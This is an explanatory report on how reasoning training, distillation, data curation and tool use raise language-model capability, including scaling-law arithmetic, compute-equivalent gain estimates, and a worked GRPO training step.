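# Reasoning Training, Distillation, Better Data and Tool Use as Sources of Near-Term Gains in Language Models

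## What are the four routes, and how is a gain in capability measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce an essay, a proof or a piece of software. For years developers improved such models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Four other routes have become more important: training a model to reason at length before it answers, training one model on the output of another (distillation), choosing or making better training data, and giving the model tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that improvements since January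 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

### How developers build a model, and where the four routes enter

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. At each position in a huge body of text, it predicts the next token. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The average error over many predictions is the loss, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of one. Because the correct answers are already in the text, nobody has to label it, and training can run over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models*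 (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as generally not yet fit for practical use. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may well follow an exam question with a second exam question.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on the same next-token prediction task with a much smaller set of good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with the known one or running the program's tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the main method behind reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before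 they answer and so need more computation each time they are used. Distillation is also mostly part of post-training. A stronger model, the teacher, writes answers or chains of reasoning, and the developer trains another model, the student, on them.

Developers work on data at every stage of training. They filter web text and remove duplicates for pre-training, select examples for fine-tuning, and need checkable problems for reinforcement learning. At any stage they can also have a model write the material, which is then called synthetic data. Microsoft changed the mix of data as it trained MAI-Base-1, using 30 trillion tokens of broad text, then 3.4 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, mathematics and code, then another 150 billion with a still larger share. Developers don't have to use every route fully. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation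 from any other company's models and reports that it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

Tool use depends on both the software around the model and the model's training. When someone uses the model, this software, called the harness, passes the model's request to a search engine or code interpreter and adds the result to the model's input. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness. The model also has to learn when to call a tool and what to do with the result. Van Duijn and colleagues place that training in supervised fine-tuning, and developers can add reinforcement learning afterward.

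### The price of more pre-training

Pre-training still works. It gets more expensive in a very regular way, though, and this regularity is the background to all four routes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of the compute. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

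L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

C is the training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), L∞ is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the remainder shrinks as compute grows. L∞ exists because text is never fully predictable, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) equates it with the entropy of natural text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

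For real numbers, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula of Hoffmann's group, whose fitting procedure had stopped too early, and got L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. If a developer always splits the compute between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, this works out to L(C) = 1.817 + 0.324 · (C/10²²)^(−0.178). Putting in successive powers of ten gives:

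| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.324 | 2.141 | |
| 10²³ | 0.215 | 2.032 | 0.109 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what remains above the floor, so each further drop of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor. The first drop of 0.109 requires 10 times as much compute, and the second requires a further factor of about 53. No amount of compute could produce a third, because only 0.106 is left above the floor.

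The compute also has to be split between model size and training data. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, its loss is about 1.97, of which 0.08 comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. An infinitely large network trained on the same amount of text would still have the 0.075 from limited data.

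The general shape of these curves is reliable enough to plan by, but their exponents are not accurate to the third decimal. Kaplan and colleagues used no floor term and found an exponent of only 0.050, which implies that halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) did include a floor and found 0.091 for newer models. Leaving out the floor accounts for part of the disagreement between exponents. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), omitting it from a fit to six models changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The corrected Chinchilla formula is based on models of up to roughly 16 billion parameters, so every row of the table after the first is an extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of the literature that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and those from small models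 unreliable.

### Benchmark accuracy

Developers measure capability on tasks rather than by loss, because people use models to do tasks. The most common measure is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a set way of marking the answers. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, or more than 99%, of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

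Pass@k is a fair measure when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt. Otherwise there is no way to tell the successes from the failures. AlphaCode, a 2022 coding system, faced a version of this problem. It generated thousands of candidate programs for each task but could submit only ten, so its developers put a lot of work into choosing which to submit.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Gains in accuracy also cannot be compared directly across benchmarks, since five points on one may reflect a much larger advance than five points on another.

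### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring all improvements in one unit, pre-training compute. They apply the new method to a model trained with compute C and measure its score, then estimate the compute C′ that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the method. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

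Researchers estimate C′ by fitting an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of ordinary models trained with different amounts of compute. In an invented example, a family of these models scores 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP, 73% at 10²⁶ and 88% at 10²⁷. Reasoning training then raises the 10²⁵ model's score to 73%. The curve reaches 73% at 10²⁶ FLOP, so C′ is 10²⁶ and the gain is 10²⁶ / 10²⁵ = 10. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used this method to compare OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, and found a gain of roughly 9 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

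If the improved model scored 99%, the same curve would imply about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a gain of nearly 40,000-fold. A training run that size would be some 20,000 times larger than the common estimate for GPT-4. There isn't enough text for it, and filling the gap with synthetic data would probably change the curve. Epoch AI calls the compute implied by a very large gain "a purely fictional hypothetical". We can still conclude from such a figure that the method beat anything pre-training could plausibly have done on that test. But we can't distinguish a 40,000-fold gain from a 4,000-fold one, because the curve is almost flat near the ceiling, and a point or two of accuracy changes the estimate by a large factor.

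Flat curves also cause problems at lower scores, and they are a large part of why the measured gain depends on the benchmark. Where extra pre-training barely raises the score, any method that helps at all appears to give an enormous gain. The extreme case is Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. For Minerva with a majority vote over many answers, Davidson and colleagues computed a gain of 12 on one science benchmark and 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark, and they regarded some of these estimates as implausibly high. The formula can also understate a gain. On a test called AQuA, the larger of two ordinary models did worse than the smaller, and the formula gave a gain of 0.05 for step-by-step prompting, although that prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

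Some of the variation reflects real differences between tasks. Toolformer, an early model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, showed a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but none on translation. A gain of 20 on one benchmark therefore may not come with the broad improvement that 20 times more pre-training would bring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* partly addresses this problem by placing models on a common capability scale built from many benchmarks, then measuring how much less compute later models need to reach the same capability.

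The answer also depends on the baseline models and their size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. They also found that separate gains do not simply multiply. One set of improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although the product of their individual gains was 21.7.

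The measure has two further weaknesses when applied to reasoning and tools. Compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, but a reasoning model also uses more compute on every answer. In Epoch AI's runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking on. And if a task requires running code or browsing the web, no bare model can do it at any size, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues declined to give figures for several agent systems for this reason. They put more weight on the overall pattern than on any single estimate. Most of the methods they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, typically for a fine-tuning cost below 1% of pre-training. It seems right to use the measure this way, as an order of magnitude with the benchmark named.

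### Task length

The third measure is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. A related measure, horizon length, is the number of consecutive steps a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, of making no mistakes. Neither measure is capped at 100%, and people can understand a time horizon of two hours without knowing the benchmark. However, measuring a time horizon requires finding long tasks and timing people on them. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, so a long time horizon on them may not carry over to other work.

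The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence published before December 2025, listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do independently. A year later, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Models like these often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved.

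## What is the argument that large gains remain untapped?

The case that these four routes have much more to give rests on four premises:

- Each route costs little beside pre-training.
- Each is young, so easy improvements remain.
- Each works on a different weakness, so developers can combine the gains.
- Each can spread from mathematics and code to other work.

People who hold one of these premises often doubt another. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, expected reasoning training to improve very quickly but thought most economically valuable tasks would stay hard to automate for a long time.

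"Untapped" can mean that developers could get more out of a method by putting in more compute or data, that the method would work on tasks nobody has tried it on, or that many developers have yet to adopt it. An argument for one of these does not support the others. Every developer could now adopt majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that it is a "one time gain", because there may be no much better way to choose among answers. Distillation from a stronger teacher can improve thousands of small models without improving the best model. Reinforcement learning on proofs could make use of far more compute without making models better at unrelated tasks such as video editing.

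When a developer adopts an existing method, the resulting gains can look like a new discovery. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discussed an example in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's models sped up because the company adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI, while many people credit coding agents that help with AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, each developer gets that jump only once.

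### The survey of 2023

Davidson and colleagues gave the early statement of the argument in December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They examined fourteen examples of what they call post-training enhancements, of five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that split up a task and pass information between copies of a model), ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Distillation came under data. The nearest thing to reasoning training was a prompt that got the model to work step by step. Most gave more than a fivefold gain and some more than a twentyfold one, usually with fine-tuning that cost under 1% of the original training. A selection shows the range:

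| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of pre-training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
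| Orca, a small model trained on a larger one's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | over 22 | about 0.04% | unchanged |

The last column matters because several of these methods shift computation from training to use. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion on school mathematics problems. But it took 200 times the small model's usual computation, which is seven or eight times what the large model needs for a single answer. That is worthwhile for a developer who wants to answer a few hard questions, but not for one with millions of users.

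Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model using a given method outperformed a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the method's gain. In one study, for example, fine-tuning the smallest model on puzzles it had written itself improved performance more than switching to the largest model, which had taken 22 times as much compute to train.

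Although the estimate is a lower bound, the sample behind it is biased toward large gains. Researchers may choose the benchmarks on which their method does best, and they are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when their own compares well with it. Methods that failed are also less likely to be published. One system in the survey, RETRO, looks up similar passages of text as it predicts the next token. Its gain was 43 on one dataset, 8 to 17 on another, and almost nothing on two more. Had its developers published only the first result, the survey would have recorded only the gain of 43. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions and to do well when people compared its answers with those of other models. Its gain was over 3,900 in those comparisons, but it had no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

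Weak comparisons also inflate the figures. The estimate for step-by-step prompting relied on a 540-billion-parameter Google model that was trained on too little text for its size. This made the benefit of a larger model look too small, and the gain from prompting look too large. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they got much lower gains.

The survey is decent evidence that many cheap methods helped by a useful amount, but poor evidence for the size of the largest gains. It called for controlled experiments with a single model family and with benchmarks fixed in advance. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes a similar experiment. The researchers trained models with several compute budgets, then let each one search its own pre-training data while it answered questions. They estimated the compute-equivalent gain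 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores rose substantially, and mathematics still improved after they removed data that overlapped with the test. So the models had failed to absorb much of their training text.

### Cost

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) still describe gains from tools, harnesses and extra computation at the time of use as highly accessible compared with the prohibitive cost of pre-training. They add that a good harness spreads freely once people know how to build it. But they also say that post-training has become increasingly resource-intensive since late 2024.

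The reinforcement learning behind early reasoning models was fairly cheap. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimates that it cost about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, or roughly 20% of the cost of pre-training. Nvidia spent less than 1% of the pre-training cost on the same stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft less than 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. However, both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning traces, many of which came from DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's, so their figures leave out what DeepSeek and OpenAI had already spent.

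Post-training is no longer a small stage at the frontier. The coding company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares post-training to pre-training in early 2023, because a complete, frontier-level job is quickly moving out of reach for groups without a lot of funding. Each FLOP also costs more in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text and uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that developers get 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. Failed experiments add further costs that aren't included in the price of the final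 run.

Total training compute has nevertheless stayed lower than many people assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. These models used less than five times the compute commonly estimated for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Anthropic credits fast algorithmic progress, but that term can include better pre-training, so the progress can't all be attributed to the four routes.

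A proper test of the cost premise would compare what the same developer gains from spending another million dollars on each stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, which trained chess models with 11 different pre-training budgets and followed them into post-training. Among models of the same size, those with more pre-training stayed ahead after fine-tuning. In chess, at least, the cheaper post-training stage built on pre-training rather than replacing it. The largest budget was about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the results are not a reliable guide to how much pre-training a given amount of post-training could replace in frontier models.

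### Room for easy improvements

Optimism in 2025 came largely from how little developers had spent on reinforcement learning. Barnett noted that DeepSeek had got strong results for about $1 million, while leading labs often spent tens of millions on pre-training, and he expected much better results as budgets grew by another few orders of magnitude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Toby Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* also attributes the industry's excitement to this low starting point. Reasoning models could also supply some of their own training data, since a trace that ends in a correct answer is a good example for the next model. Garrison Lovely noted in The Obsolete Newsletter that almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but OpenAI announced o3 about three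 and a half months after its predecessor.

The advantage of a low starting budget is temporary, because each tenfold increase in spending costs ten times as much as the one before. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million costs an extra $900,000, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million. On the roughly log-linear curves that OpenAI and DeepSeek published, each of these increases raises scores by about the same number of points.

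Cost limits the growth of reasoning training, and its recent pace also can't last long. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after o1. At that rate, compute for reasoning training would grow 1,000-fold in a year, while the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold. If reasoning training started with a hundredth of the compute of the largest runs, it would catch up in about ten months. After that, as Epoch AI argued in May 2025, it can grow only as fast as training compute as a whole.

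The premise is partly about money, but a young method may also have obvious improvements that nobody has tried, and the size of a budget doesn't limit those. For example, when OpenAI researchers had people mark each step of a solution as well as the final answer, the verifiers they trained improved as much as they would have with about eight times more compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year, but the record is short, since nearly all the enhancements that researchers had studied dated from 2022 and 2023.

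Some writers still defend the premise. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes models that keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they had in training. He considers this ability recent and thinks labs are still learning to produce it, through better management of the model's context and through teams of models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, warns that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3.

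A developer could test for gains from more compute by raising it while keeping the training recipe fixed, and for gains from better recipes by comparing last year's with this year's on the same base model and budget. If only the first experiment shows gains, the method still improves with more compute, but the easy improvements to the recipe have already been found.

### Different weaknesses

The methods can be combined because they address different weaknesses. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, a search engine supplies facts the model never learned, and reasoning training helps with problems that take many steps. Goemans and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs tools to find security flaws and a lot of computation to test many possible attacks. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, combined methods had the highest gains, including one above 220 for WebGPT when it also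 chose the best of several answers. They put little weight on this finding and suspected diminishing returns when several methods serve the same task.

A fair test of whether two methods' gains multiply needs four versions of one model: one with neither method, two with one method each, and one with both. If one method alone gives a 5-fold gain and the other a 4-fold gain, and they work on separate weaknesses, the two together should give a 20-fold gain. A combined gain near 5-fold would mean that they mostly fix the same mistakes.

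### Work beyond mathematics and code

Barnett predicted that reinforcement learning would bring the largest gains on what he called pure reasoning tasks, where pre-training text already contains much of the relevant knowledge and answers are easy to check. He thought legal writing and financial modelling might qualify, but that video editing would not, because little of the skill is written down and a person must take time to judge each editing decision.

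Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) found essentially no improvement from reasoning on only about 10% of the benchmarks it compared, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the others. The benchmarks that showed no improvement included tests of creative fiction and of guessing where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, so a count of benchmarks overstates how widely reasoning helps. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain where reasoning helps, though, because several reasoning models beat the larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) supports the view that the gap between pretrained models and the best post-trained ones depends on the task.

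"Spread" could mean two things here. Training on mathematics might make a model better at law without any legal training, or developers might have to build a new way of scoring legal work and train the model on that. The second is much more expensive, and developers have to repeat it for every field. Researchers could test for the first by training a model with reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, then having experts judge its work in other fields without knowing which model wrote it.

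### Unused capability in existing models

Some of the gain may come from capabilities that today's models already have but no one has yet put to use. People call this unused capability an overhang, though Quantium's *Your AI can do more than your organisation knows how to ask* uses the term for the gap between what AI systems can do and what companies use them for. The post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that most of GPT-3's now-known abilities were unknown when OpenAI released it, and that today's companies hurry on to the next model before they have studied the last one.

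Experiments support the idea that pretrained models have unused abilities. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. A hundred parameters can hold very little knowledge of how to do a task, so the pretrained model must already have had most of what it needed. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 post-training runs on two small base models. Runs from the same base model largely improved on the same rarely solved mathematics problems, but there was only weak agreement between the two base models. The abilities that post-training can bring out therefore seem to depend heavily on the base model.

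Anthropic's figures also support this argument, though less directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's pre-training losses, which don't reflect any gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Training after pre-training accounts for most of that difference, whether it brought out existing abilities or added new ones.

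Several people who replied to the overhang post thought the untapped gains had shrunk or at least stopped growing, because reinforcement learning has now achieved many of the easy ones. One guessed that using far more computation on each answer would bring forward abilities otherwise expected over the next 6 to 12 months, at a much higher price. Another pointed out that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on a software benchmark with little more than a command line, compared with 74% with a fuller setup. Larger gains may remain in messier work, such as running a small shop, because developers have put much less effort into it than into coding.

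One of the replies proposed a good test of whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used them as skilfully as possible. Anyone with enough computing power could try this on old open-weight models. They would have to limit new training, because enough of it would turn an old model into a new one.

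## How does reinforcement learning make a reasoning model, and how much does it gain?

Reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model by trial and error, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. The developer needs problems with checkable answers and a base model that sometimes gets some of them right.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With a group of eight answers, one step on one problem works like this:

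1. The model writes eight separate answers, each with its own chain of reasoning. They differ because the program picks at random among the likely tokens.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose two of the eight are correct.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25, from each reward. A correct answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Researchers call these numbers advantages.
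4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that every token of a correct answer becomes slightly more probable, given the text before it, and every token of a wrong answer slightly less probable. A larger advantage means a larger adjustment.

Leaving out some safeguards, the change to the parameters follows

g = (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

G is the number of answers, Aᵢ is the advantage of answer yᵢ, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer given problem x. The symbol ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. In the example, the two correct answers have a combined weight of 2 × 0.75 / 8 = +0.1875, and the six wrong ones have a combined weight of −0.1875. The step therefore moves the model toward its average correct answer and away from its average wrong one.

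The group mean estimates how hard the problem currently is for the model. An older algorithm, PPO, gets a similar estimate from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which predicts the final reward from a half-finished answer. This is difficult because the model may later correct a mistake, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1*. With careful tuning, they got PPO close to GRPO on a mathematics test, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute and is simpler to run.

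Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour or two errors that cancel out, the training update reinforces those as well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes this problem to the reward arriving only at the end of the answer. The method relies on averaging over thousands of groups, where good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones and so become more probable overall.

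DeepSeek's original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop this division because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that the division raised these problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7% on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. But the division isn't clearly a fault, because in their simulation, which replaced each problem with a single adjustable probability, the hardest problems improved with it and stalled without it.

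### Groups that give no signal

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, so the model learns nothing from the tens of thousands of tokens it may have written. The same happens if all eight are correct, because every advantage is then 1 − 1 = 0.

This happens often. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, all G answers agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

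| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | All 8 answers agree | All 16 agree | All 64 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates for their large problem set and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would give no training signal. Larger groups help with hard problems but waste computation on medium-difficulty ones.

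*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposes discarding groups whose answers all receive the same score and sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. With plain GRPO, the team's 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students. Five changes raised that to 50%, with this filter, added last, accounting for the rise from 42%. Because the team added the changes one after another, the eight-point gain measures the filter's effect when combined with the other four, not its effect alone.

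The filter can't help with a problem that the model never solves. Partly for this reason, researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacks.

### From prompts to R1-Zero

Developers first got models to reason in steps with prompts. In 2022, researchers found that including a few worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step", raised scores on complex problems. But as Barnett explained for Epoch AI, longer chains of reasoning brought diminishing gains for models like the original GPT-4, and better prompts did little to change that.

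OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, announced in September 2024, to make better use of its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). A majority vote over 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI put more compute into training and as it let the model reason for longer. The company published few details of how the training worked.

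In January 2025, DeepSeek published its recipe for R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using no example solutions. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer in marked sections. The model was rewarded for answering correctly and for following this format. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 answers to each. Guo and colleagues report that over 10,400 steps, the model's AIME 2024 score in single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

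The run cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's total for R1, the more polished model that followed, was $294,000, including R1-Zero. That is less than a third of the $1 million Epoch AI had estimated, although DeepSeek's figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Some of the growth depended on the maximum answer length. When DeepSeek doubled that limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

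Longer answers are not always a sign of better reasoning, however. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's effect by its length, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer is penalized only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the growth in answer length. When they removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy held up. They also found that R1-Zero's answers with more self-correction were not necessarily more accurate. The rise in the AIME score is much better evidence of improvement, though it is now dated, since Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has reached 97.0% on the following year's contest.

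### The size of the gain

Epoch AI used compute-equivalent gain to measure reasoning training against training a larger model. It compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium and high effort, and o3 at high effort. It also compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it tested with and without extended thinking. The tests were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and a mock AIME.

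For each developer, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to its models' scores and used it to estimate the gains. These ranged from 1, which means no gain, to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were paired with. On these tests, then, developers got roughly the effect of a tenfold larger pre-training run for a small increase in training compute, but each answer cost more.

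Users can turn off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. Epoch AI measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking off, and credited that gain to training. It credited the further gain with extended thinking on to longer thinking, and found that the two contributions were about equal. These factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers.

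Epoch AI calls its estimates "highly uncertain", for several reasons:

- **The pairs are partly guesses.** OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case the comparison with GPT-4o also counts improvements that had nothing to do with reasoning. The Claude comparison assumes that 3.7 is 3.5 with reasoning training added. In support, Epoch AI points to Anthropic's own description of 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet".
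- **The curve leaves out other progress.** Later models in a family have better algorithms as well as more compute. A curve that credits compute with the whole improvement makes extra compute look too effective, and so makes the gain from reasoning look too small.
- **There is little data.** Epoch AI couldn't fit a good curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data.

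The gain also varied between tests. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on roughly 10% of benchmarks, so the gain there was effectively a factor of 1. A gain of about tenfold is a fair summary for the first reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, but it is not a good estimate for writing or for the models of late 2026.

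### Why checkable work gains most

A training run requires checking a huge number of answers. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million over its 10,400 steps. A program can check that many, but a person spending five minutes on each would need more than 200 working years.

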